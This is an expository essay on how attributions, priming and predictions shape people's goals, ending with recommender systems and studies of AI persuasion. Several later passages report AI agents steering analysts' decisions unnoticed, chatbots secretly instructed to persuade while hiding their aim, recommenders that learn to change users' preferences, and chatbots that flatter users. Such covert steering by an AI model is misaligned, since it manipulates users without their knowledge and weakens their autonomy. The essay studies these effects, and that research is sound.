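Niu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Reciprocal Relationships among the Educational Expectations of Fathers, Mothers, and Adolescents*, followed 3,403 Chinese children and their parents every year from fourth to ninth grade. They tested whether a parent's expectation in one year predicted the child's in the next, after accounting for what the child already expected, and whether the child's expectation predicted the parent's in the same way. Influence seemed to run in both directions. Between fourth and fifth grade, children's expectations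 predicted their fathers' later expectations more strongly than the reverse. Daughters' expectations predicted their parents' more strongly than sons' did.

If influence runs both ways, an adult who seems to have given a child a goal may have first got it from the child. The tutoring student may have said something hopeful about teaching long before the adult's remark and forgotten saying it. But the study cannot prove influence in either direction, because a good school report could raise the parent's expectation immediately and the child's a year later.

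Other research on mothers and adolescents measured aspirations directly, in 332 families over six years. Mothers' mistaken beliefs about how far their children would go in education predicted the children's own aspirations, which in turn predicted how far they went. Of these studies, this one comes closest to tracing an attribution to a goal and then to a later outcome. But the mothers' beliefs were not randomly assigned, and a mother who expects her son to go to college may also save for it, which makes college easier to aspire to.

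A much larger study, of 16,197 tenth graders in the United States, separated what parents expected their children to achieve from what they wanted them to achieve. Parents' expectations predicted their children's own expectations two years later and their children's educational and occupational expectations at 26. Parents' wishes had mostly small and mixed effects, and children did worse the further their parents' wishes exceeded what the parents expected. Peters's argument about the would-be pianist and his mother would predict this difference. Another possible explanation is again that the parents' expectations were accurate, since parents base them partly on what they can see.

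By 26, many people have left home and no longer hear their parents' expectations every day, so it is less likely that parents alone are keeping a plan in place. But people who went to college because of their parents now have a degree and a professional's prospects, and what they expect at 26 may reflect those.

### Why people resist some attributions and keep others

William Swann came to think that his early work with Snyder had overlooked half the process, because some targets had vehemently resisted their labels. Swann's *Identity Negotiation* sets out self-verification theory, which develops Lecky's idea that people try to stay true to their view of themselves. According to the theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. A stable self-view helps them predict what will happen to them and avoid situations where they expect to fail.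 Their friends also expect them to stick to it.

In a 1982 experiment by Swann and Craig Hill, people played a game with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. When they had to decide who would lead the next round, the partner told them that they seemed either dominant or submissive. People who saw themselves as dominant became especially dominant after hearing that they seemed submissive, and people who saw themselves as submissive became especially submissive after hearing that they seemed dominant. Those who got a chance to respond to the partner hardly changed how they rated themselves afterwards, while those who didn't get the chance changed more.

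Many experiments on labels give people no good way to dispute the label. Kraut's canvasser called people generous and then moved on to the next house, and people labeled by an advertisement can't correct it. If Swann is right, labels may have less effect than these experiments suggest on people who can answer back, as a student can when an adult tells them what they want.

In the 1984 study that Peters cites, Swann and Robin Ely tested interviewers' expectations against people's views of themselves. They chose people who were either certain or uncertain about how extraverted they were, and told interviewers to expect the opposite of each person's self-view. The interviewers asked questions that encouraged people to describe themselves in line with this false expectation. Peters reports that confident interviewers tended to prevail over people who were unsure how extraverted they were. People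 who were certain resisted, and the interviewers eventually revised their expectations. The experiment measured how people presented themselves in an interview, so those who went along with the interviewer may have done so only during the conversation.

An attribution can also backfire if it exaggerates what someone already believes. Swann and colleagues asked people leading questions about the roles of men and women that implied more extreme views than they held. People who were unsure of their beliefs moved towards the implied view, while those who were sure argued against it and ended up less extreme than before. Telling a student who is keen to teach "You've never wanted to do anything but teach" might make them think of other things they have wanted to do.

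However, people don't resist everything that conflicts with their self-view. Ayduk et al., in *Consistency over flattery*, cite a 2010 meta-analysis which found that self-verification mainly affects whether people think feedback is accurate, while their feelings about it depend more on whether it is flattering. Ayduk et al. suspect that this contrast appears partly because earlier studies relied on self-reported feelings. If the contrast is real, an insecure student could be delighted to hear "You're a born teacher" without believing it.

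Swann thinks a self-view changes for good only if the person reorganises how they see themselves and the people around them start treating them accordingly. This usually begins when someone's age or role changes, as when a graduate student joins the faculty and colleagues start to treat them differently. By this standard, a single remark about teaching is unlikely to change a student's self-view for good, but starting a job as a classroom assistant might.

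The motive that makes people reject attributions can also help preserve a new self-view once they have accepted it. Swann and Predmore (1985) gave people false test results that contradicted how they saw themselves, then left them for five minutes with either their partner or a stranger. Partners who shared the person's self-view protected it from the false results, but strangers did not. These partners protected even low self-views from positive results. In another study, college students were more likely to plan to change roommates if their roommate thought either better or worse of them than they thought of themselves.

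These studies concern traits such as dominance and likability, but a student who has come to think of themselves as a future teacher might behave similarly. They might look for friends who take the plan seriously, avoid people who laugh at it, and mention it to everyone they meet in their first week in a new city. A year later, a researcher would find the student surrounded by people who expect them to teach, and might conclude that those people were sustaining the goal. To find out whether the student holds the goal themselves, the researcher would need to know who brought it up first.

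## Why people often fail to notice where a goal came from

A student who wants to be a teacher may not know who first brought up the idea. They may have forgotten that an adult once said, "You want to be a teacher." They may remember the remark but think it made no difference. Or they may believe they wanted to teach before anyone mentioned it, when in fact they had no career in mind.

These mistakes have different causes, and a person can make one without making the others.

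| What the student misses | Why it is easy to miss | What could correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The adult attributed a goal to them | The adult only implied it, perhaps by introducing them to the staff as a future colleague, or the student has forgotten it | Someone else who was there |
| The remark affected them | They cannot compare their life with one in which the adult said nothing | An experiment with many students |
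| They used to want something else, or nothing definite | They kept no record, and they read their present goal into what they did back then | An old diary |

A good memory would help the student recall the remark and their earlier plans. But the student could not tell from these memories whether the remark had any effect, so even an observant person with an excellent memory can be wrong about that.

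### Giving reasons without seeing causes

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people know what they think and feel but often cannot observe the mental processes behind their judgements and behaviour. When asked why they did something, people give the explanation that seems most plausible, which is often the one an outsider would give. Their explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

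"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

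Critics thought this was an unfair test. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers could see the effect of position only because they compared many shoppers, whereas each shopper made a single choice. They also worried that the theory would be hard to refute if every correct explanation counted as a lucky guess. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while doing a task, and that many of the errors arise because researchers ask for reasons afterwards.

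The shoppers' explanations may also have been incomplete rather than false. A shopper who said the last pair felt smoother may really have had that impression, and the pair's position may have caused it. Similarly, a teacher who says "I love seeing a child understand something" may be giving a true reason for teaching, even if an adult's remark first led them to look for that pleasure.

Smith and Miller's objection makes the shoppers' mistake easier to excuse, but it doesn't make people's denials of influence more reliable. Like the shoppers, the student can't see what would have happened otherwise, so the student's confidence that the remark made no difference is poor evidence that it didn't.

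### Preferences that explain a choice

In *Inaccurate self-knowledge formation as a result of automatic behavior*, Bar-Anan, Wilson and Hassin (2010) consider whether such mistakes change how people see themselves, which Nisbett and Wilson did not examine. They imagine a student called Sarah who volunteers as a chemistry tutor partly to feel smarter than her classmates. If she doesn't realise this, she may decide that she did it because she likes helping people, and that belief may affect what she does next.

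Researchers tested this idea with priming, which means exposing people to words or stories about something to see whether it affects what they do. In the first two studies, with 62 and 70 male students, some men read a story that ended with a man asking a woman if he could come into her home. The others read a version without the romantic ending. All the men then considered two online tutoring sessions, one with a woman and one with a man. One session would cover ways to improve attention and the other ways to prevent illness, and the researchers varied which tutor taught which topic. They also staged a computer failure so that the men rated their interest in the topics before telling anyone which tutor they preferred.

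Men who had read the romantic version were keener on the woman's session and reported more interest in the topic she was going to teach. In the second study, they were also more likely to describe themselves as the kind of person who cares about that topic. When asked for their reasons, 96% of the men in the first study and 98% in the second mentioned only the topic.

The men may have known why they preferred the woman but been embarrassed to admit it, so the third study used a goal that people are happy to admit to. Seventy-six students solved a word puzzle, which for some included words such as "donate" and "kind". They then chose between two word games, one that let them help the researchers and one that involved competing. Students who had seen the helping words chose the helpful game more often and said they liked that type of game more. No one wrote that they had chosen it to help.

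In the fourth study, 127 students read about someone who planned either to earn money or to return a CD. They then chose between two trivia games, one of which had banknotes in its picture. They learned whether their game was easy or challenging only after choosing it, so its difficulty could not have influenced their choice.

| Study and primed goal | Support for the option that suited the goal, primed | Same, not primed | Extra liking for a feature of that option, primed | Same, not primed |
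|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meeting women | 5.83 out of 8 | 4.77 out of 8 | 1.14 | −0.13 |
| 2. Meeting women | 6.03 out of 8 | 5.09 out of 8 | 1.03 | −0.44 |
| 3. Helping | 61% chose it | 38% chose it | 0.70 | −0.42 |
| 4. Earning money | 60% chose it | 45% chose it | 1.13 | −0.17 |

For the first three studies, the last two columns compare people's liking for the topic or type of game that came with the option to their liking for the alternative. For the fourth, they show how much more people said they liked challenges when their chosen game turned out to be challenging rather than easy. All these ratings used nine-point scales.

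The students in the fourth study then chose between reading tips on making money and tips on pursuing challenges. Among those who had read about earning money, 59% chose the tips on challenges if their game had been challenging, compared with 24% if it had been easy. Among those who had not, the figures were 47% and 46%. The students who had read about earning money seem to have explained their choice of game by a taste for challenges, or for easy things, and then acted on that explanation. This is close to what the FIAT hypothesis predicts, although choosing a page of tips is a very small step towards a goal.

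The statistical evidence is fragile. Most of the main results only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and in the fourth study the story's effect on which game people chose was not significant (p = 0.085). A more direct test compared how much primed and unprimed people who chose the same option liked its topic or type of game. As expected, primed people liked it more in each of the first three studies, but none of these differences was significant on its own.

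In the fourth study, the story raised the share of people choosing the game with banknotes by 15 percentage points, so most readers would probably have made the same choice without it. If only the people whose choice it changed needed a new explanation, then to produce the average difference of 1.1, their liking for challenges would have to differ by about 7.5 points on a nine-point scale, which seems too large. Either the story affected how people explained themselves in some other way, or the result is partly due to chance.

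### Catching a goal from someone else

People might also pick up a goal from another person without realising it. In *Goal contagion*, Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004) proposed that people automatically infer the goal behind someone's behaviour and, if they find it attractive, start to pursue it themselves. This differs from attribution because nobody tells the person anything about their own goals. For example, a student might adopt the goal of teaching just by watching an older friend prepare lessons.

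In the best-known of a set of six studies, people read about a student who planned either to work on a farm, which implied a wish to earn money, or to volunteer. They then heard that they could do another task for money if they finished a computer task early enough. Wessler and Hansen (2017) write in *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion* that those who had read about the farm job worked faster, especially if they were short of money, and reported no awareness of being influenced. In other studies, people did not take up a goal when the person they read about pursued it in an unacceptable way.

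Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues (2020) tested the money goal again in a preregistered study, *When your goals inspire my goals*. Participants read about a student who planned either to work in a supermarket or to volunteer. In the first experiment, 84% of those who read about the supermarket job said that the student wanted to earn money, compared with 9% of those who read about volunteering. In the final experiment, with 300 people, the supermarket story did not make people work faster to reach a paid task or perform better once they got there. In a larger analysis of 378 people, the evidence favoured no effect by about seven to one for speed and five to one for performance.

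So people recognised someone else's goal without adopting it, but the study did not repeat the original exactly. The researchers first tried a story closer to the original, then rewrote it because only 36% of readers inferred that the student wanted money. They also told everyone about the chance to earn money, which may have given them all the same goal whatever they had read.

Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2021), in *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?*, combined 48 results on goal contagion from 4,751 people. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person who had observed the goal ahead of about 62% of those who had not. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to 0.15, enough to put that person ahead of about 56%, and the margin of error included zero.

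People can also report an influence that researchers can't find. In a pilot study by Wessler and Hansen, 67 people read about a student who spent her time either studying or socialising, then sorted words into academic and social ones. Afterwards, 23 suspected that the reading had affected their sorting. But the two groups sorted the words in much the same way, whether or not the researchers included those 23, so people's suspicions about what influenced them may be no more accurate than their denials.

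### How weak the priming evidence is

Some researchers view priming as a whole more favourably. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies and found an average effect on behaviour of 0.37 standard deviations, which remained stable after adjustment for possible publication bias. Priming with words for an action had less effect when researchers made the action less valuable to participants, which suggests that people's goals play some part in priming.

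But several well-known priming results have failed to replicate. Dai and colleagues also cite an earlier review of experiments that exposed people to images or ideas of money. The review found effects in both published and unpublished reports, but not in preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data. Statistical corrections can estimate how many unfavourable studies are missing, but they may not detect that researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. The preregistered studies are therefore more convincing than a large average. Some primes probably affect behaviour, but it is hard to know which, and a slightly faster mouse click is weak evidence that someone can acquire a career goal this way.

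The choice-blindness experiments also support the claim that people invent reasons for their choices, so that claim doesn't depend on priming. Bar-Anan and colleagues also argue that a mistaken explanation affects later choices, and the choice-blindness experiments are better evidence for this than their own studies.

### Experts who took an AI agent's side

A person can know who advised them and still misjudge how much the advice mattered. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent. The analysts had to judge whether an advice programme had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and whether the cooperative should extend it to all its members. They made four decisions about method and then a recommendation. For each of these five choices, a coin flip determined which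 of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know that the researchers had given it a preference.

On the questions of method, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. According to OBOZ.UA's Ukrainian news report *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, analysts who already had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

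The analysts may have known that the agent influenced them even though they left it out, because people who have to justify a statistical method normally give statistical reasons. Their judgements about ownership are better evidence of whether they noticed its influence. Fifty-two percent considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as the others.

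The analysts were partly right about the recommendation itself. When the agent argued for extending the programme, 54% of them recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent argued against, and this difference could have been due to chance. But the options the agent had favoured on the four earlier questions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mostly through the calculations behind it. Similarly, an adult may suggest a summer job that makes teaching seem the natural choice, and the student may then decide for themselves to apply for teacher training.

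The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. They also made each choice themselves, which may be why so many felt the result was theirs, unlike the people who had to copy out goals a language model had written for them. The researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences strong, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work.

### Whether hidden influence is stronger

Open persuasion can change people's views more than covert persuasion does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the two in an experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert arguments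 shifted people's views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted them by 21.

This doesn't mean that secrecy weakens an argument, because the open conversation was about the policy throughout, while someone who mostly asked the chatbot for recipes might have come across few of its covert arguments. The effect of a persuasive conversation may also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system's effect on people's attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points just after a conversation to 1.9 when they recontacted the same people in September 2026. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain.

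In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and varied only what people knew about the chatbot. It moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. When people also saw its instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, their views moved only 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions argued back more, but did not leave the conversation sooner.

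Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI system, so the plain label added little. The full disclosure revealed both that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and that it had been instructed to hide this, so it's unclear from the experiment which of the two made people more resistant. Still, hiding the purpose of an argument seems to make it more persuasive, as long as people pay attention to the argument itself.

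Attributions may work differently from the policy arguments tested in these experiments, because an attribution such as "You want to be a teacher" is a claim about the listener. In the advertising experiments, people changed how they saw themselves only when they thought an ad was based on their own behaviour, so an attribution may also have little effect if the listener doesn't recognise it as one. Even a student who recognises it might take it less seriously after learning its purpose, for example if they discovered that the adult was paid to recruit trainee teachers.

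Researchers could test this by having a chatbot tell people that they seem to want to teach. One group would hear it in passing over several weeks, and another in a single conversation about their future. Half of the second group would know that the chatbot had instructions to promote teaching. A third group's chatbot would never mention teaching. The researchers would record everyone's career plans beforehand. Months later, they would ask people what the chatbot had said about them, whether it had affected their plans, and what they had wanted before they first used it. They could check people's memories of the chatbot's remarks against the transcripts, and their memories of their earlier plans against the original records. To find out whether the remarks had affected people's plans, they would have to compare the groups.

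## How a system that predicts preferences can make its predictions true

A recommender system chooses videos, products or posts by predicting what people will like. It can act on a prediction within seconds and adjust to the response, while an adult who tells a student "You want to be a teacher" may wait years to find out what happens. If a student watches one video about teaching, the system may predict that they are interested in teaching and show them ten more, and the student may then become interested. If they do, an engineer who checks the prediction a month later will find it correct, whether or not it was correct at the start.

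*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, with a statistical model in place of a rumour. Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted and give them extra care, which keeps some of them from coming back. A recommender could have either effect, because a student who sees ten videos about teaching may become more interested in the subject or get sick of it.

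### Stable predictions and good ones

When people's behaviour changes, engineers usually retrain the model by fitting it again to newer data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it gives the same model. They call a model performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data that its own use would produce.

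Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for students. Suppose that, without any prediction, 70% of students who tutor and 30% of those who don't would say they want to teach. A system now shows each student a predicted chance of wanting to teach, and seeing it shifts the true share by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%.

If the system shows tutors a prediction of 70%, the share who want to teach rises to 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the share to 74.8%, and both eventually settle at 75%, where the prediction is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it. But a model that showed tutors 83%, and the other students 17%, would have a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though only 77% of the tutors would then want to teach. The exaggerated predictions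 make each group more uniform, and a student's answer is easier to predict when more of the group gives the same one.

In general, if μ is the original distance from 50% and ε is the strength of the influence, the two predictions lie at these distances from 50%:

stable = μ / (1 − ε)

optimal = μ / (1 − 2ε)

With μ and ε both at 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. They are equal only when the prediction has no influence.

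Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in people's behaviour. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones, so they will predict fairly well.

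However, a model can predict well and still be bad for the people it makes predictions about. If a bank's high rates cause the defaults it predicts, its model can be stable even though its customers would be better off with lower rates. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out that a firm can predict well either by learning how people behave or by steering them, and that a firm with enough influence may profit from steering. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) adds that the designer's choice of error measure can favour some outcomes over others. In the example above, squared error favoured a school in which students were more sharply divided about teaching.

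Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data. This is a poor assumption for goals, because a student who has been told for a year that they want to teach may respond differently from one who has never been told this. To see how goals might change over time, we need a model in which earlier predictions can affect how people respond to later ones.

### A toy model of a student and a predictor

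The numbers in this model are invented for illustration and do not estimate how fast real goals change. Let g be how strongly a student wants to teach, from 0 to 1, and let a be the system's estimate of g. The student starts at 0.2 and the system wrongly starts at 0.8. In each round, the student's goal moves a tenth of the way towards the estimate, and the estimate moves three tenths of the way towards the goal:

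new g = g + 0.1 × (a − g)

new a = a + 0.3 × (g − a)

The table also shows what happens with the two rates swapped, so that the student is easier to influence and the system is slower to learn.

| Round | Goal, fast-learning system | Estimate, fast-learning system | Goal, slow-learning system | Estimate, slow-learning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
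| 2 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The gap shrinks by 40% in every round, whichever side moves faster. The two sides converge on a weighted average of their starting values, and each side's starting value gets more weight the faster the other side moves. This average is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.35 with the fast-learning system and 0.65 with the slow-learning one.

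Both systems end up with a perfect estimate, although the student's goal rose by 0.15 in one case and by 0.45 in the other. A system that never updated its estimate would also end up with a perfect one, without learning anything about the student, because the student would eventually move all the way to 0.8. So a perfect final estimate doesn't show that the system had no influence. As with the adult's remark, finding out whether it did would take a record of the student's earlier goals or a comparison group.

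People are probably not this pliable. A student who has never enjoyed standing in front of a class will keep being reminded of that, whatever an app recommends. We can represent this by adding 0.1 × (0.2 − g) to the goal in each round, which pulls it back towards its original strength of 0.2. With the fast-learning system, the goal now rises to about 0.31 after four rounds, then falls, and is within 0.01 of its original strength after forty. The estimate follows it down to 0.2. If the system never updates its estimate of 0.8, the goal settles at 0.5, halfway between its original strength and the estimate. The estimate then stays wrong by 0.3, and this lasting error would be a warning sign.

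The return to 0.2 depends on the original aim staying fixed. Suppose instead that the aim moves a twentieth of the way towards the current goal in each round, as it might if the student were gradually making the goal their own. With the fast-learning system, everything then settles at 0.26. The system corrects its mistake as quickly as before, but the mistake permanently changes what the student wants.

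### When training rewards changing the user

The system in the toy model influences the student only as a side effect of estimating the student's preferences. Many systems also learn which actions bring in the most clicks or viewing time, and changing the user may be one way to increase these.

Designers often describe this kind of reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. In each round, the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. A fixed reward function sets how much each action is worth. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let this function change. In their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the user has a "cognitive state" that includes whatever affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change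 that state, so the user may come to welcome something they would have rejected earlier.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them, so the first one counts as −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three rounds, the gains outweigh the initial loss, so a system that maximises the total will always choose to convert him. The system can learn this without being programmed to persuade Bob, as long as it tries conspiracy theories often enough during training to find the higher total.

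Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn by trial and error have roughly this objective, because they count each click according to what the user likes at the time. They also prove a result for simple cases in which the system can permanently switch a user from one set of preferences to another. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch.

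Making the system plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. A system that planned just one round ahead would not convert Bob, because doing so loses 100 points at first. But it would choose clickbait, which gets a click now and makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait because it would take the later losses into account.

Judging everything by what the user wanted at the start doesn't solve the problem either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would act to keep him believing them.

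Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should satisfy.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Can reward turning the user into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it leaves even more room for influence |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or keep serving them after the user regrets them |
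| Natural shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the user change for the better, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often allows the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring all later rounds | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
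| Privileged reward | That of one version of the user whom the designers consider the right judge | Someone has to decide which version that is |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of the user the system could bring about, none of whom may be worse off than with no system | Often allows the system to do nothing |

The first four objectives in the table, along with the myopic and privileged ones, can all reward influence that the user would object to. The other two avoid this by ruling out most influence, including the kind a student might want from a tutor. Carroll and colleagues think that perhaps no objective can avoid this trade-off, partly because the mathematics leaves out what makes influence acceptable. If the example were about novels instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob were a boy who hated reading until a patient teacher got him hooked, the numbers could be the same, but most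 people would approve of the influence.

They link some of these objectives to current practice. Companies train chatbots partly on people's comparisons of finished answers, which resembles the final-reward objective and may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. But real training methods match these objectives only approximately, and the examples prove that each objective can go wrong without showing how often it does. Several of the definitions also require knowing how a user's preferences would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe that, just as nobody can observe whether someone would have become a teacher without an adult's remark.

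### Whether retraining corrects a bad start

Whether a system's early mistakes fade was a matter of whether the student's original aim stayed put in the toy model, and two theories from 2026 differ on much the same point. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that it does. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases how long people watch them. The actual time also depends on something the predictions cannot change, such as the video's quality. Hardt calls this the stable signal:

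average watch time = α × signal + β × prediction

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a poor video has a signal of 1 and a good one a signal of 2. The platform starts out badly wrong, predicting four minutes for the poor video and one minute for the good one. People then watch the poor video for 2.5 minutes and the good one for 1.5, and these times become the next predictions. After another round, both predictions are 1.75 minutes. After one more, the good video is ahead, and the predictions eventually settle at one minute for the poor video and two for the good one.

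If the platform's influence is stronger, with β above 1, each round of retraining inflates the predictions further. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions prevents this, however strong the influence. With such a penalty, of size δ, the predictions settle at α / (1 + δ − β) times the signal, which keeps them in the right proportion to one another but generally makes them the wrong size.

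This is good news about bad starting guesses, but the predictions still influence people. In the two-video example, people end up watching both videos for twice as long as they would without that influence. The ranking is also guaranteed to stay the same only if the predictions influence both videos' watch times equally. Hardt's formulas allow the influence to vary, and if β is 0.8 for the poor video and 0.2 for the good one, watch times settle at 2.5 minutes for the poor video and 1.25 for the good one. Similarly, a student who starts out keener on geology than on teaching, but is more suggestible about teaching, could end up on a teaching course.

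Hardt's results also suggest a way to detect influence that doesn't show in a model's final accuracy. The prediction for the poor video went from 4 to 2.5 to 1.75. The second change was half the size of the first, so β is 0.5. Three successive versions of a model are therefore enough to measure how strongly it affects its own data, as long as nothing else changes in the meantime. This would be much harder with career plans, because a teenager's interests change for many other reasons.

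Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop the assumption that anything about the user stays fixed. In their theory, a model that generates images or text offers a user several outputs, and the user picks a favourite. The model trains on the favourites, and the user's preferences drift towards whatever the model now tends to produce. If the model trains on nothing else, an output with a large enough early lead becomes the only one the model produces and the one the user likes best. Almost any output could end up in this position, depending on where the process started.

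But if the company mixes in enough data from outside the loop, the model and the user reach the same end point wherever they start. That end point depends on which data the company mixes in. Wei and colleagues present the outside data as a safeguard against a collapse in variety, but they also provide a method for choosing data that leads to a desired end point. If real preferences drifted as they do in the theory, the company would be choosing what its users come to like. Wei and colleagues tested their theory on image and text generators, so it is still unknown whether people's preferences drift this way.

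A company that tests a system on some of its users could also draw the wrong conclusions about the rest. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what a model can learn from a sample of people who react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample makes the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. For example, pupils who volunteer to try a careers app might take up its suggestions, while pupils whose school makes them use it might resist. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong a model can be in such situations, but the limits get looser as more people change their behaviour in response, so the system's makers can be less sure of what they have learned about people.

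### What predictions do to people

The best way to test whether a prediction makes itself true is to give people a false one. The dating site OkCupid did this and described the results in a blog post, Rudder (2014), *We Experiment On Human Beings!*. The site shows pairs of users a match percentage, calculated from their answers to questions. It told pairs whose real figure was 30% that it was 90%. Normally, according to CNN's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014), a first message between users with a 30% match led to a conversation 10% of the time. Pairs who saw the false figure sent more first messages, and a larger share of those led to an exchange of at least four messages.

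The site also told good matches that they were bad ones. Pairs did best when they had a high match percentage and were told so, so the calculation measured some real compatibility. But Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth" if a pair can have only one of them.

Exchanging four messages is weak evidence that two people like each other. One reader commented that she had sat through two-hour dates with people who bored her because the site had predicted a match of over 90%. She hoped the dates would improve, but they didn't.

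A prediction can also come true only in the data. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) and *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) found that people's ratings move towards a predicted rating they have seen. In the 2013 paper's laboratory experiments, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. If someone gives a film four stars because the site predicted four, the site appears to have been right. It then treats the rating as fresh evidence of the person's taste, even though its own prediction influenced that rating. Cosley and colleagues warn that such ratings may also be less useful for recommending films to others.

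*The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment on the film site MovieLens that randomly varied which films the site recommended to each member and asked members what they expected of films they had not seen. The recommendations changed those expectations and, through them, what people watched. But a person with fixed tastes could respond in the same way, because they could learn that a film is probably good without coming to like a new kind of film.

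*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 predictions MovieLens members made of their own film ratings with the ratings they gave at least a day later. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger systems trained by the researchers. This suggests that people know things about their tastes that a recommender has not picked up, so the recommender has not simply created those tastes.

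Members' forecasts of their own ratings could be self-fulfilling too, since a person who expects to enjoy a film may enjoy it more. Chen and colleagues checked this using members who had rated a film years earlier, forgotten it and told the site they had not seen it. These members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, which the forecasts could not have affected, so self-fulfilment seems to explain little of members' accuracy. However, members ignored 98.8% of the site's requests for a forecast, and those who answered may know their own tastes unusually well.

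### Field experiments on feeds

Unlike the one-off choice of a film, a social media feed adjusts to its users all day. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made these videos more likely to appear in the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users, stopping for each user once they had received one.

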